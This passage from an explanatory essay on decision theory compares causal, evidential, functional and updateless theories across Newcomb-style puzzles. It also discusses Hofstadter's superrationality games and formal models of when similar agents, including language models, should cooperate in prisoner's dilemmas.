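- FDT: E(V | do(output of the procedure on *x* = *a*))

In Ann's game against her exact copy, the causal graph has no arrow from her act to the copy's. The FDT graph adds a variable for the output of their shared decision procedure, with arrows to both acts. Setting this variable to "cooperate" gives each player 2 points and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so she cooperates.

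In the last formula, Ann also stops using the observation *x* to revise her beliefs about the world and uses it only to identify which output she is setting. This small change comes from an older theory and produces FDT's strangest advice.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked how to write the decision program of an AI. The program, S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai's answer goes roughly like this:

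1. Treat each way the universe might be as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and give each one a starting probability.
2. For each possible output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X. Every part of every universe that runs S on X then receives Y, and so does every part that runs a different program logically equivalent to S.
3. Estimate how the universes would then unfold. Nobody can do this with certainty, so Dai simply assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities.
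4. Return the Y with the highest expected utility across all the universes.

An ordinary agent that observes X rules out the universes that X contradicts. Dai's agent keeps them in, because its answer to X may still matter there, for instance if someone there is predicting that answer. A universe where nothing depends on the answer adds the same value to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

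The agent can still learn. Dai has it forecast the colour of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white, and it adjusts after each draw just as a textbook statistician would, because the best plan for forecasting is one that responds to the draws. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalizes a later version in which the agent chooses its whole plan at once. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, it calculates

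EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows *f*. It finds the best mapping and then does whatever that mapping prescribes for the input it actually receives. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have FDT agents choose policies in this way, and the two theories agree on all the cases below.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it also develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to Ann, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

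Suppose that the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion. Under EDT, refraining is worth 99% of a million, or $990,000, and smoking is worth 1% of a million plus $1,000, or $11,000, so Ann refrains. Under CDT, her chance of survival is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking gains her $1,000, so she smokes. FDT and updateless theory also favour smoking, since the lesion doesn't depend on how she reasons.

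Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, or take one box and refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky argued that the cases differ. If a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can bind herself to take one box before a 99% reliable predictor makes its forecast, she will do so, because the commitment will cause that box to be full. She will turn down a commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing about the lesion.

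The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT differently, with the *tickle defence*. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and Ann can notice that craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she notices it, she has her evidence about the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. If the craving makes her certain that she has the lesion, smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so EDT also favours smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and add that the original problem is unfair to EDT, because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They suggest that philosophers abandon the example.

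The tickle defence may undermine EDT's case for cooperation. Eells's full version also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and by Lewis's argument such an agent should then defect against a twin. This depends on whether Ann can notice, before choosing, everything that links her choice to her copy's. A craving for cigarettes is easy to notice, but Ann can know that she feels inclined to cooperate without knowing what she will conclude, and that conclusion is what she shares with her copy. So it seems possible to accept the defence for lesions and reject it for twins, at least when the twins are very alike.

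### Parfit's hitchhiker

Ann is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For Ann, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is safely in the city, CDT favours keeping the money. So does EDT, because she already knows that she survived, and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. If Ann follows either theory and knows it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. FDT and updateless theory compare the two policies instead:

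- Pay on arrival: 99% × −$1,000 + 1% × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- Keep the money: 99% × −$1,000,000 + 1% × $0 = −$990,000

An updateless agent therefore pays the driver, even though the ride is over. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million only to people who would leave the thousand behind even after seeing the million. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares distrust these intuitions because they change with the story. EDT at least treats the two cases alike, since an evidential agent refuses to pay after the ride and takes both boxes after seeing the million. Before seeing the boxes, the same agent would pay for a blindfold, because it would then leave the thousand behind and could expect the million.

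### XOR blackmail

Ann hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. (XOR means "exclusive or".) Ann receives the letter, which explains all this.

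Under EDT, she pays. Given the letter, paying means that there are certainly no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that there certainly are and she loses $1,000,000. Under CDT she refuses, since the money has no effect on termites. FDT and updateless theory lead to the same refusal by way of the policies. If the rumour has a 10% chance of being true, then:

- Paying costs 10% × $1,000,000 + 90% × $1,000 = $100,900
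- Refusing costs 10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A policy of paying affects only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. People who would pay receive it when their house is fine, and people who would refuse receive it when their house is infested. The tickle defence does not help, because Ann would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly. Carlsmith found this extortion case close to decisive against EDT. It does look worse for EDT than the lesion case, since anyone able to predict an evidential agent this well could take its money repeatedly.

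### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a reliable predictor, Omega, who tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives Ann $10,000, but only if she would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Ann hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand. Nesov also stipulates that there is no other Ann collecting the prize in a parallel world where the coin landed heads.

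CDT and EDT both favour refusing, because Ann knows the coin landed tails and paying would only lose her $100. The updateless policy is to pay, because before the toss, a policy of paying on tails had an expected value of 50% × $10,000 − 50% × $100 = $4,950. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this case, but their formula also favours paying, because Omega's decision if the coin lands heads depends on what Ann's procedure would output on tails.

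According to LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT would have agreed to the deal if someone had asked them in advance. A symmetric version strengthens the case for paying. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if Ann pays and would also have paid had it landed the other way. Anyone who would pay either way is certain to gain $9,900, while anyone who refuses gets nothing. In the original version, though, someone who pays on tails loses money. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) still recommends paying but explains it as cooperation with one's past self, which may be easier to accept than the claim that paying is rational after the coin lands tails.

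| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, or smoke with the tickle defence | Smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, with the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
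| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

### "Why ain't you rich?"

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how well its followers do, and they think FDT beats both rivals on that test. One-boxers have long made the same argument against two-boxers. In *Riches and Rationality*, a causal theorist called Chloe gives an evidential theorist called Erica the usual answer, that Erica ended up richer because she had more money in front of her. Chloe then reminds her of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Erica's theory favours taking both boxes there, so she too ends up poorer than people who leave the thousand, and she would need Chloe's answer to excuse herself.

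Lewis asked whether a predictor could make followers of EDT worse off than others by rewarding people in advance for choosing against it. He showed that this is impossible in the ordinary set-up, because once the predictor has convincingly announced the reward, choosing that way becomes good news and EDT recommends it. It is possible with transparent boxes, where the chooser can already see what is inside and the choice brings no news about it. It seems, then, that only people who judge by policies can use the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" without facing it themselves.

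Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) still have to explain why the problems used to compare decision theories are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only its followers. Losing that contest doesn't count against a theory, because the reward depends on how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes they take. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, someone could punish everybody who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would. The punishment would depend only on the act, but that agent would always lose.

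Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that causal theorists consider Newcomb's problem unfair, and that success depends on whom one compares. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, CDT followers do better. Among everyone who might have received one, FDT followers may do better, because fewer of them get letters. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and cites Levinstein and Soares's presentation of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), as an example. He measures a theory by how well a population would do if everyone in it had to follow the theory. This measure is clear, but a two-boxer has no obvious reason to accept it as a test of what one person should do. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise concludes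 that the argument from performance does not settle the dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against CDT without comparing agents' winnings. Death, who predicts perfectly, will come for Ann tomorrow in the city she chooses, whether she stays in Damascus or flees to another city. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, giving her a 50% chance of survival. If she thinks she will stay with probability *q*, CDT tells her to treat Death's location as independent of her choice, so staying seems to offer a survival chance of 1 − *q* and fleeing a chance of *q*. One of these is at least 50%, so she refuses to buy the coin, although she knows that she will die without it. Schwarz is unconvinced that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong in cases like this, but turning down the coin is hard to defend.

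### What if the procedure had given a different output?

Under FDT, Ann must imagine that her procedure returns "defect" when it actually returns "cooperate". A deterministic procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. The earlier objection about determinism could be answered by imagining a machine with different code, but here the code stays the same, so Ann has to imagine that the mathematics is different.

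Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, says that we have no good model of how to do this. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box would contain a round square. Ann's probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would be certain of both basic arithmetic and something that contradicts it. It is also unclear whether the procedure's answers to other problems should stay the same. Schwarz wonders why Ann can't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects, since such agents are possible.

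Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback, and their formula works only if someone supplies the graph of dependencies. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. But mathematicians do this before they know the answer, and Ann may already know what her procedure returns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that such suppositions still lack a mathematical definition. It replaces them with an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its surroundings, so considering an act changes what it expects similar agents to do. This agent again treats its acts as evidence, so anyone taking this approach would need to show how it avoids EDT's mistakes.

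The calculations for the hitchhiker and the mugging avoided this problem because each story states how reliably a predictor responds to each policy. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, similarly argues that updateless theory can compare policies without supposing anything impossible if the decision can be drawn as a game with known probabilities. The problem remains for agents who have to work out for themselves whether a stranger's reasoning depends on theirs.

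### Bombs, blackmail and calculators

Schwarz also thinks that FDT gives "insane" advice. In his example, a scandal will ruin you unless you make a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT favours refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you have already been blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

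In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more vivid case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted left, there would be no bomb. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that you should choose the act with the best outcome when you know exactly what each act will bring.

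Demski replied in the comments that this is like criticizing a bet after seeing it lose. A policy of going left saves $100 almost every time, and it is worse on average only if burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

But by the time you see the bomb, you have already lost the bet, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters. Another commenter noted that updateless decision theory assigns value to whole histories of the world and doesn't account for a wish that *this* copy, rather than a simulation of it, should survive. People with that wish may reasonably go right.

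MacAskill's other objections bear more directly on cooperation. One is that a predictor needn't model anybody's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor may only need to know the chooser's nationality. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and favour taking both boxes, although the case for one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such crude predictors. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, draws a similar distinction using only CDT. He argues that realistic predictors would rely on statistical patterns, so people should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser, and then Aaronson's reason for taking one box applies. However, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves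 that in some simple problems, CDT cannot reach the policy that was best beforehand, under a broad class of rules for an agent's beliefs about which copy it is. Neal also recommends defecting in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the calculator is computing something different. If its meaning is reversed, the calculator is doing the same sums in another notation. The calculator's physical workings don't determine which interpretation is correct. Demski admits that this is a big challenge, though he thinks that anyone who explains minds as computations faces it too. The problem matters little for two copies of one program, but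 it could mean that there is no answer to whether Ann shares a procedure with an alien.

Both critics offer other ways to get cooperation. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess characters as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act even when it is best to be a person who cooperates. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others. If Ann values her copy's points as much as her own, CDT recommends cooperating, because she loses 1 point and her copy gains 2 whatever the copy does. This works without acausal influence, but only for agents that already care about each other, and strangers with different goals may not.

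### Learning what the other agent did

Suppose Ben, a near-copy of Ann, has already chosen, and she sees that he cooperated. Under EDT, her choice is no longer evidence about his. She gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she defects. She would also defect if she saw that he had defected. EDT therefore gives an agent a reason to cooperate with someone like itself only while it doesn't know what the other has done.

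Whether an updateless agent still has reason to cooperate after seeing Ben's move depends on how Ben chose it. Suppose he predicts how Ann will respond if she sees him cooperate, is right 90% of the time, and cooperates only if he expects her to do the same. If her policy is to cooperate when he does and otherwise defect, she averages 90% × 2 + 10% × 1 = 1.9 points. If she always defects, she averages 10% × 3 + 90% × 1 = 1.2. An updateless Ann therefore cooperates when she sees him cooperate. But if Ben's choice matches only what she would have done without seeing his move, it doesn't depend on how she responds to seeing it, and an updateless agent defects as well.

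An agent might also learn the other's move by reasoning about it. If an evidential agent becomes sure of a distant partner's move this way, it will decide not to cooperate, so it may have reason to stop thinking early. An updateless agent can work out its partner's move and still cooperate, provided that the partner's choice depends on what the agent would do after working it out.

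## How alike must two agents be before cooperation pays?

Few agents have an exact copy. Most possible partners are only somewhat like Ann, so any argument for cooperating with them requires an estimate of how similar they must be. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter posed a version of this problem to twenty friends who he thought were alike in the way that mattered.

### Hofstadter's letter

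*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the *Scientific American* columns in which Hofstadter described a game he ran with twenty friends. He asked each friend to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. In every pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. A defector who met a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would therefore receive $57 if all of them cooperated and $19 if all of them defected, while a lone defector would receive $95. Hofstadter told his friends not to consult anyone, and to try to make as much money as possible rather than to beat the others.

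He expected most of them to cooperate, for the following reasons:

1. All twenty face the same problem, and each knows that the others are about equally bright.
2. If reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons well will arrive at the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though nothing passes between them.
3. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect.
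4. Each of them prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they assume that equally rational players in a symmetric game will choose alike, pick whatever is best on that assumption, and count on the others to do the same. He would apply this reasoning even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. Similarly, a child who spots a slip in a sum and changes her answer from 49 to 39 now expects that the other children wrote 39 too, without imagining that her correction changed their answers.

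Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators got $15. None of the cooperators whose reasons he quotes shared his own reason for cooperating. One had tossed a coin, another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep over the letter. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

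The result shows that step 2 assumes a lot, even about a group of clever people who know the same columnist, but it doesn't refute superrationality, which is a principle for ideal reasoners. A causal decision theorist can also accept the first three steps. She can agree that reasoning gives everyone the same answer and hold that the answer is D. Step 4 works only if a player may choose by comparing the two outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice, and CDT and its rivals disagree about whether a player may do that.

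One defector, Scott Buresh, used his own mind as a sample. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, and calculated that defecting would then earn him about three times as much. His forecast was almost exactly right. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had left this last calculation out of the sample, since other calculating people would make it too. But the tickle defence can be used again, here in favour of defecting. Buresh's leanings may already have given him all the evidence he was going to get about his friends, in which case his final decision added none.

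### A lottery for twenty players

In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, superrational players do badly if they all do the same thing. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who cannot contact one another, and says that each may send a telegram. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins anything, including when all twenty send one or none do.

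They can, however, all adopt the same random procedure. If each player sends a telegram with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one arrives is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^19

because any of the twenty could be the sender and the other nineteen must all hold back. The slope of this expression is 20 × (1 − *p*)^18 × (1 − 20*p*), which is positive while *p* is below 1/20 and negative above it. So the best procedure is to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance of a single winner is then (19/20)^19, or about 38%. (Hofstadter gives just under 37%, which is the limit as the number of players grows.) Each player's own chance of winning is a little under 2%.

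A player whose roll comes up wrong seems to have nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that anyone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. His reply needs more than the assumption that the players think alike. Suppose Ann has rolled badly. If the others reason exactly as she does, sending a telegram means that all twenty send one and she wins nothing, but she also wins nothing by holding back. An evidential agent in her position would be indifferent, and would send the telegram if she thought there was any chance that the others were holding back while she gave in. Her only reason to hold back is that obeying the die was the best policy before she rolled it, so superrational players must also be updateless to do well in this game.

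Randomizing doesn't help in the running example. If Ann and her copy each cooperate with probability *p*, using separate dice, each can expect 1 + *p* points, so they should cooperate with certainty.

Hofstadter then ran a real lottery for his readers. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. He estimated that 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each of them had rolled a 6,667-sided die and submitted one entry only if a chosen face came up, the prize would have averaged nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry each and fourteen claimed a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Others filled their postcards with definitions of still larger numbers. These huge claims made the prize too small to pay out. A few people wrote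 to say they had rolled the die and lost.

### The threshold

To work out how much likeness Ann needs, suppose that Ben will cooperate with probability *q*₁ given that she cooperates and with probability *q*₀ given that she defects. In the running example, where cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 2, an evidential agent compares these two values:

- Cooperate: 2*q*₁
- Defect: 1 + 2*q*₀

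Cooperating is better when 2(*q*₁ − *q*₀) is more than 1. Writing *d* for the difference *q*₁ − *q*₀, which is how much likelier Ben is to cooperate given that Ann does, the condition is

2*d* > 1

so *d* must be more than 1/2. For other sizes of gift, the size of the gift times *d* must exceed the cost of giving it. Biologists use an inequality of the same form, Hamilton's rule, to work out when evolution favours helping a relative, with genetic relatedness in place of *d*.

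Under CDT, Ann would ignore *d*, and under FDT she would count only the part of it that comes from shared reasoning.

Often it is easier to estimate how frequently two agents match. If Ben matches Ann with probability *p* whichever act she chooses, then *q*₁ is *p* and *q*₀ is 1 − *p*, so *d* = 2*p* − 1. For *d* to be more than 1/2, *p* must be more than 3/4, which is Lewis's threshold for these payoffs. The requirement falls quickly as the gift grows:

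| Gift to the other player, at a cost of 1 point | *d* must exceed | Chance of matching must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1/2 | 75% |
| 5 points | 1/5 | 60% |
| 10 points | 1/10 | 55% |
| 100 points | 1/100 | 50.5% |

The last row is less encouraging than it may look for anyone who hopes to cooperate with barely similar strangers, because a *d* of 1/100 is very hard to tell from zero or from a slightly negative *d*. If *d* is negative, cooperating is evidence that the other player will defect.

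In Hofstadter's game, a player who cooperates expects 3*q*₁ dollars, where *q*₁ is the probability that the partner cooperates too. A player who defects expects 1 + 4*q*₀ dollars, where *q*₀ is the probability that the partner cooperates in that case. The difference between these probabilities, *d*, isn't enough to determine which act has the higher expected payoff, because a partner's cooperation adds $3 to a cooperator's payoff and $4 to a defector's. If the players are equally likely to match after either act, cooperation pays when they match more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%.

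Ann could estimate *d* by treating her own choice as a sample of how people like her behave. Hofstadter's slogan for this idea was "to sample yourself is to sample the field". Suppose she knows nothing else about how such people behave, and thinks that every rate of cooperation between 0 and 100% is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the standard formula for this situation, the next such person will cooperate with probability 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she doesn't. That makes *d* 1/3, which is too low for cooperation to pay in either the running example or Hofstadter's game.

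If Ann then reads the results of 100 earlier players, her own choice becomes one more data point, and *d* falls to about 1/100. A person's choice is therefore better evidence about others when she knows less about them. For *d* to exceed 1/2 in this kind of case, Ann would have to start out expecting most people like her to make the same choice, without knowing whether that choice is to cooperate or defect.

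### Alike in what respect?

Two agents' choices can match very often without being linked. Suppose Ann and Ben each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Their choices match 90.5% of the time, which is above the 75% threshold. But Ben is as likely to cooperate when Ann defects as when she cooperates, so *d* is zero and Ann should defect. The 75% threshold holds only if Ben is as likely to match Ann when she defects as when she cooperates. A record of their past games might contain too few defections to show whether he is.

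Even identical agents can act independently. If Ann's program and its copy each decide whether to cooperate by drawing their own random number, nothing connects the two draws. But the programs still choose the same probability of cooperating, and they should take their likeness into account when they choose it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran into this ambiguity when they first drafted an instruction telling a language model only that it was some percentage "similar" to its opponent. Models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a general resemblance in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and as the chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. Only the second is close to *d*. The third fits the two programs with separate random draws.

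Two agents can be very similar overall and still differ in the way that matters for cooperation. Two people might agree on 95% of a long questionnaire about science, morals and personality, but choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma because one accepts EDT and the other CDT. On the other hand, if Soares is right that agents only have to share the reasoning behind the choice, a stranger who is unlike Ann in nearly every other way might still be a good partner. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a similarity score justifies cooperation only so far as it is evidence about how the other player will act in the game, and that otherwise it may be merely a "persuasive label". As evidence that such labels also influence people, they cite an experiment in which participants were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

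### An equilibrium for similar players

So far we have considered only Ann's choice, taking Ben's probabilities as given. Game theorists want to know which patterns of play would be stable if everyone reasoned this way. Their usual standard for stability is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

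Kundu and colleagues propose a variant for players who are alike to some degree. Take a symmetric game in which everyone plays the same strategy *s*, which may be a single act or a random mixture. Ann considers switching to another strategy, *t*. She assumes that each of the other players would switch with her with probability *b*, and would otherwise stay with *s*. If no player can expect to gain from any switch judged in this way, *s* is a **b-similarity equilibrium**. For two players, writing *u*(*x*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, the condition is that for every *t*

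*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × *u*(*t*, *t*) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(*t*, *s*)

When *b* is 0, nobody switches with Ann, so stability is the same as Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone switches with her, so the only stable strategies are those that are best when everyone uses them. The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium (2010) uses a similar test, in which each person considers whether they would want everybody to make the same change. Roemer's test is a rule for cooperators rather than a forecast of what others will do.

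In the running example, suppose both players are cooperating and getting 2 points each. If Ann switches to defecting, she gets 1 point if Ben switches too and 3 if he doesn't, which averages 3 − 2*b*. This is no better than 2 when *b* is at least 1/2. Now suppose both are defecting and getting 1 point each. If Ann switches to cooperating, she gets 2 points if Ben switches too and 0 if he doesn't, which averages 2*b*. This is better than 1 when *b* is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2. Ben's chance of cooperating changes by exactly *b* when Ann switches, so *b* has the same role as *d* and the threshold is the same as before.

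In some games, similarity removes a bad equilibrium instead of creating a good one. Suppose that in a stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 5 each, a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. Both hunting stag is stable at every level of similarity *b*, but both hunting hare is stable only if 5*b* is at most 3. When *b* is above 3/5, only the better outcome is stable.

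Kundu and colleagues also proved a bound on how much similar players can lose by failing to cooperate. Let *R* be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any b-similarity equilibrium of a two-player game, each player gets at least the payoff from the best common strategy minus *R* × (1 − *b*). In the running example *R* is 3 and the best common strategy gives each player 2 points, so with *b* at 0.9 each gets at least 1.7. They actually get 2. With *n* players who are all equally similar, the maximum loss under the bound is *R* × (1 − *b*^(*n*−1)), because the proof relies on the case in which everyone else switches too. For twenty players with *b* at 0.9, this is 86% of *R*, so the bound guarantees very little.

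### Larger groups and small doubts

A game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented shows how much this can matter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who didn't push get nothing. Hofstadter would not push, but Wolf would, even if the other players were all logicians.

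Hofstadter found that he could argue himself into Wolf's view through what he called "reverberant doubt". Ann thinks someone in the group might waver a little, so she wavers a little too. Because the players are alike, the others are probably wavering as well if she is, and that gives her a much better reason to push. Players who are better at reasoning about each other may reach this point sooner. Likeness works against cooperation here because it lets Ann treat her own doubt as evidence of theirs.

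Very little doubt about the others is enough to make pushing the better choice for Ann. If each of the other nineteen holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth $1,000 × *q*^19 to her, which exceeds the $100 she would get for pushing only if *q* is above 88.6%. The b-similarity condition gives the same threshold. If everyone is currently pushing, switching to holding back earns Ann $1,000 only if all nineteen others switch too, so *b* must be above 88.6%.

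Cooperation is less fragile in other large groups, where a few people who don't contribute reduce the benefit without destroying it. Suppose each person can put one point into a common pool, which then grows by half and is shared equally. By Kundu and colleagues' formula, everyone in a group of three contributes once *b* is above 50%. The threshold is about 65% in a group of twenty, and it stays below 67% however large the group gets.

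These figures also depend on the theory's assumption that each player decides whether to switch with Ann independently of the other players. That may not be true of similar agents. Twenty instances of one program would presumably switch together or not at all. If the nineteen others in Wolf's game all made the same choice, Ann would need only a 10% chance that they would switch with her. In a large group, it therefore matters how similar the others are to each other as well as to Ann.

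Some games have no *b*-similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues' example works like rock, paper, scissors with a prize for matching. The winner gets 2, the loser gets −2, and if both make the same choice, each gets 1. This game has no such equilibrium when *b* is between 0 and 1.

- If both always play rock, each gets 1. Switching to paper brings 1 if the other player switches too and 2 if not, so it pays to switch.
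- If both choose at random, each averages 1/3. Switching to rock brings 1 if the other player switches too and still averages 1/3 if not, so again it pays to switch.

Kundu and colleagues proved that every other mixture also fails. Random play is stable at *b* = 0 and playing rock is stable at *b* = 1, but no strategy is stable at any value in between, even 0.999. Symmetric games with two players and two acts always have an equilibrium if both players agree on how similar they are.

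The theory assumes that Ann may treat her own change of mind as evidence about other players, so it won't persuade a causal decision theorist. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theory mainly as a description of how language models reason about similarity. They doubt that they can settle whether ideal agents should reason that way. They also take *b* as given, although much of the difficulty is in finding its value.

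### Seeing how different the other agent is

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute between EDT and CDT by moving the choice to an earlier stage. Two people, called principals, each pick a policy for an agent to play for them. Before the agents act, each sees a number that measures, perhaps with some error, how differently the two policies handle the decision. An agent can then cooperate if the number is low and defect if it is high. The principals are playing an ordinary game. If Ann's principal gives her a less cooperative policy, this *causes* the number to rise, which causes Ben to cooperate less.

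In the simplest version, each principal picks only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and separately for each agent. In the running example, both thresholds are 1, so the gap is 0 and neither agent ever sees a difference above 1. Both therefore always cooperate.

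Suppose that Ann's principal tries to gain by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap between the thresholds is 0.1, so Ann cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Ben cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Ann saves 0.2 points by cooperating less often, but she loses 0.2 points because Ben gives her 2 points 10% less often. Her principal gains nothing, and would lose if the gift were larger than 2.

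Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. Any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also stable if both principals pick it, and so is always defecting. The equilibria also depend on the shape of the error. If it follows a bell curve and the payoffs are those of the running example, no equilibrium threshold can be above the middle of the curve, so each agent cooperates at most half the time.

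A player's *security level* is the payoff they can guarantee themselves against an opponent who is trying to hurt them. In the first of two general theorems, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any outcome that gives both players at least their security levels is an equilibrium for some choice of difference signal. One such signal is 0 if both principals submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise, and each prescribed policy punishes the other player when it sees a 1. A single number can therefore support exactly the same set of outcomes as letting the agents read each other's entire source code.

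This theorem is weaker than it might seem, because it lets the signal's designer call almost anything "different". In the running example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, with a signal that counts these two policies as alike. The second theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the signal treat the players symmetrically, that copies look at least as similar as any other pair, and that agents be able to look thoroughly different without revealing how they will act. The game must also be symmetric, and each act must add a fixed amount to each player's score whatever the other does, as in the running example. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Roughly, this is because a principal who was getting less could do better by copying the other's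 policy.

### Can agents learn to do this?

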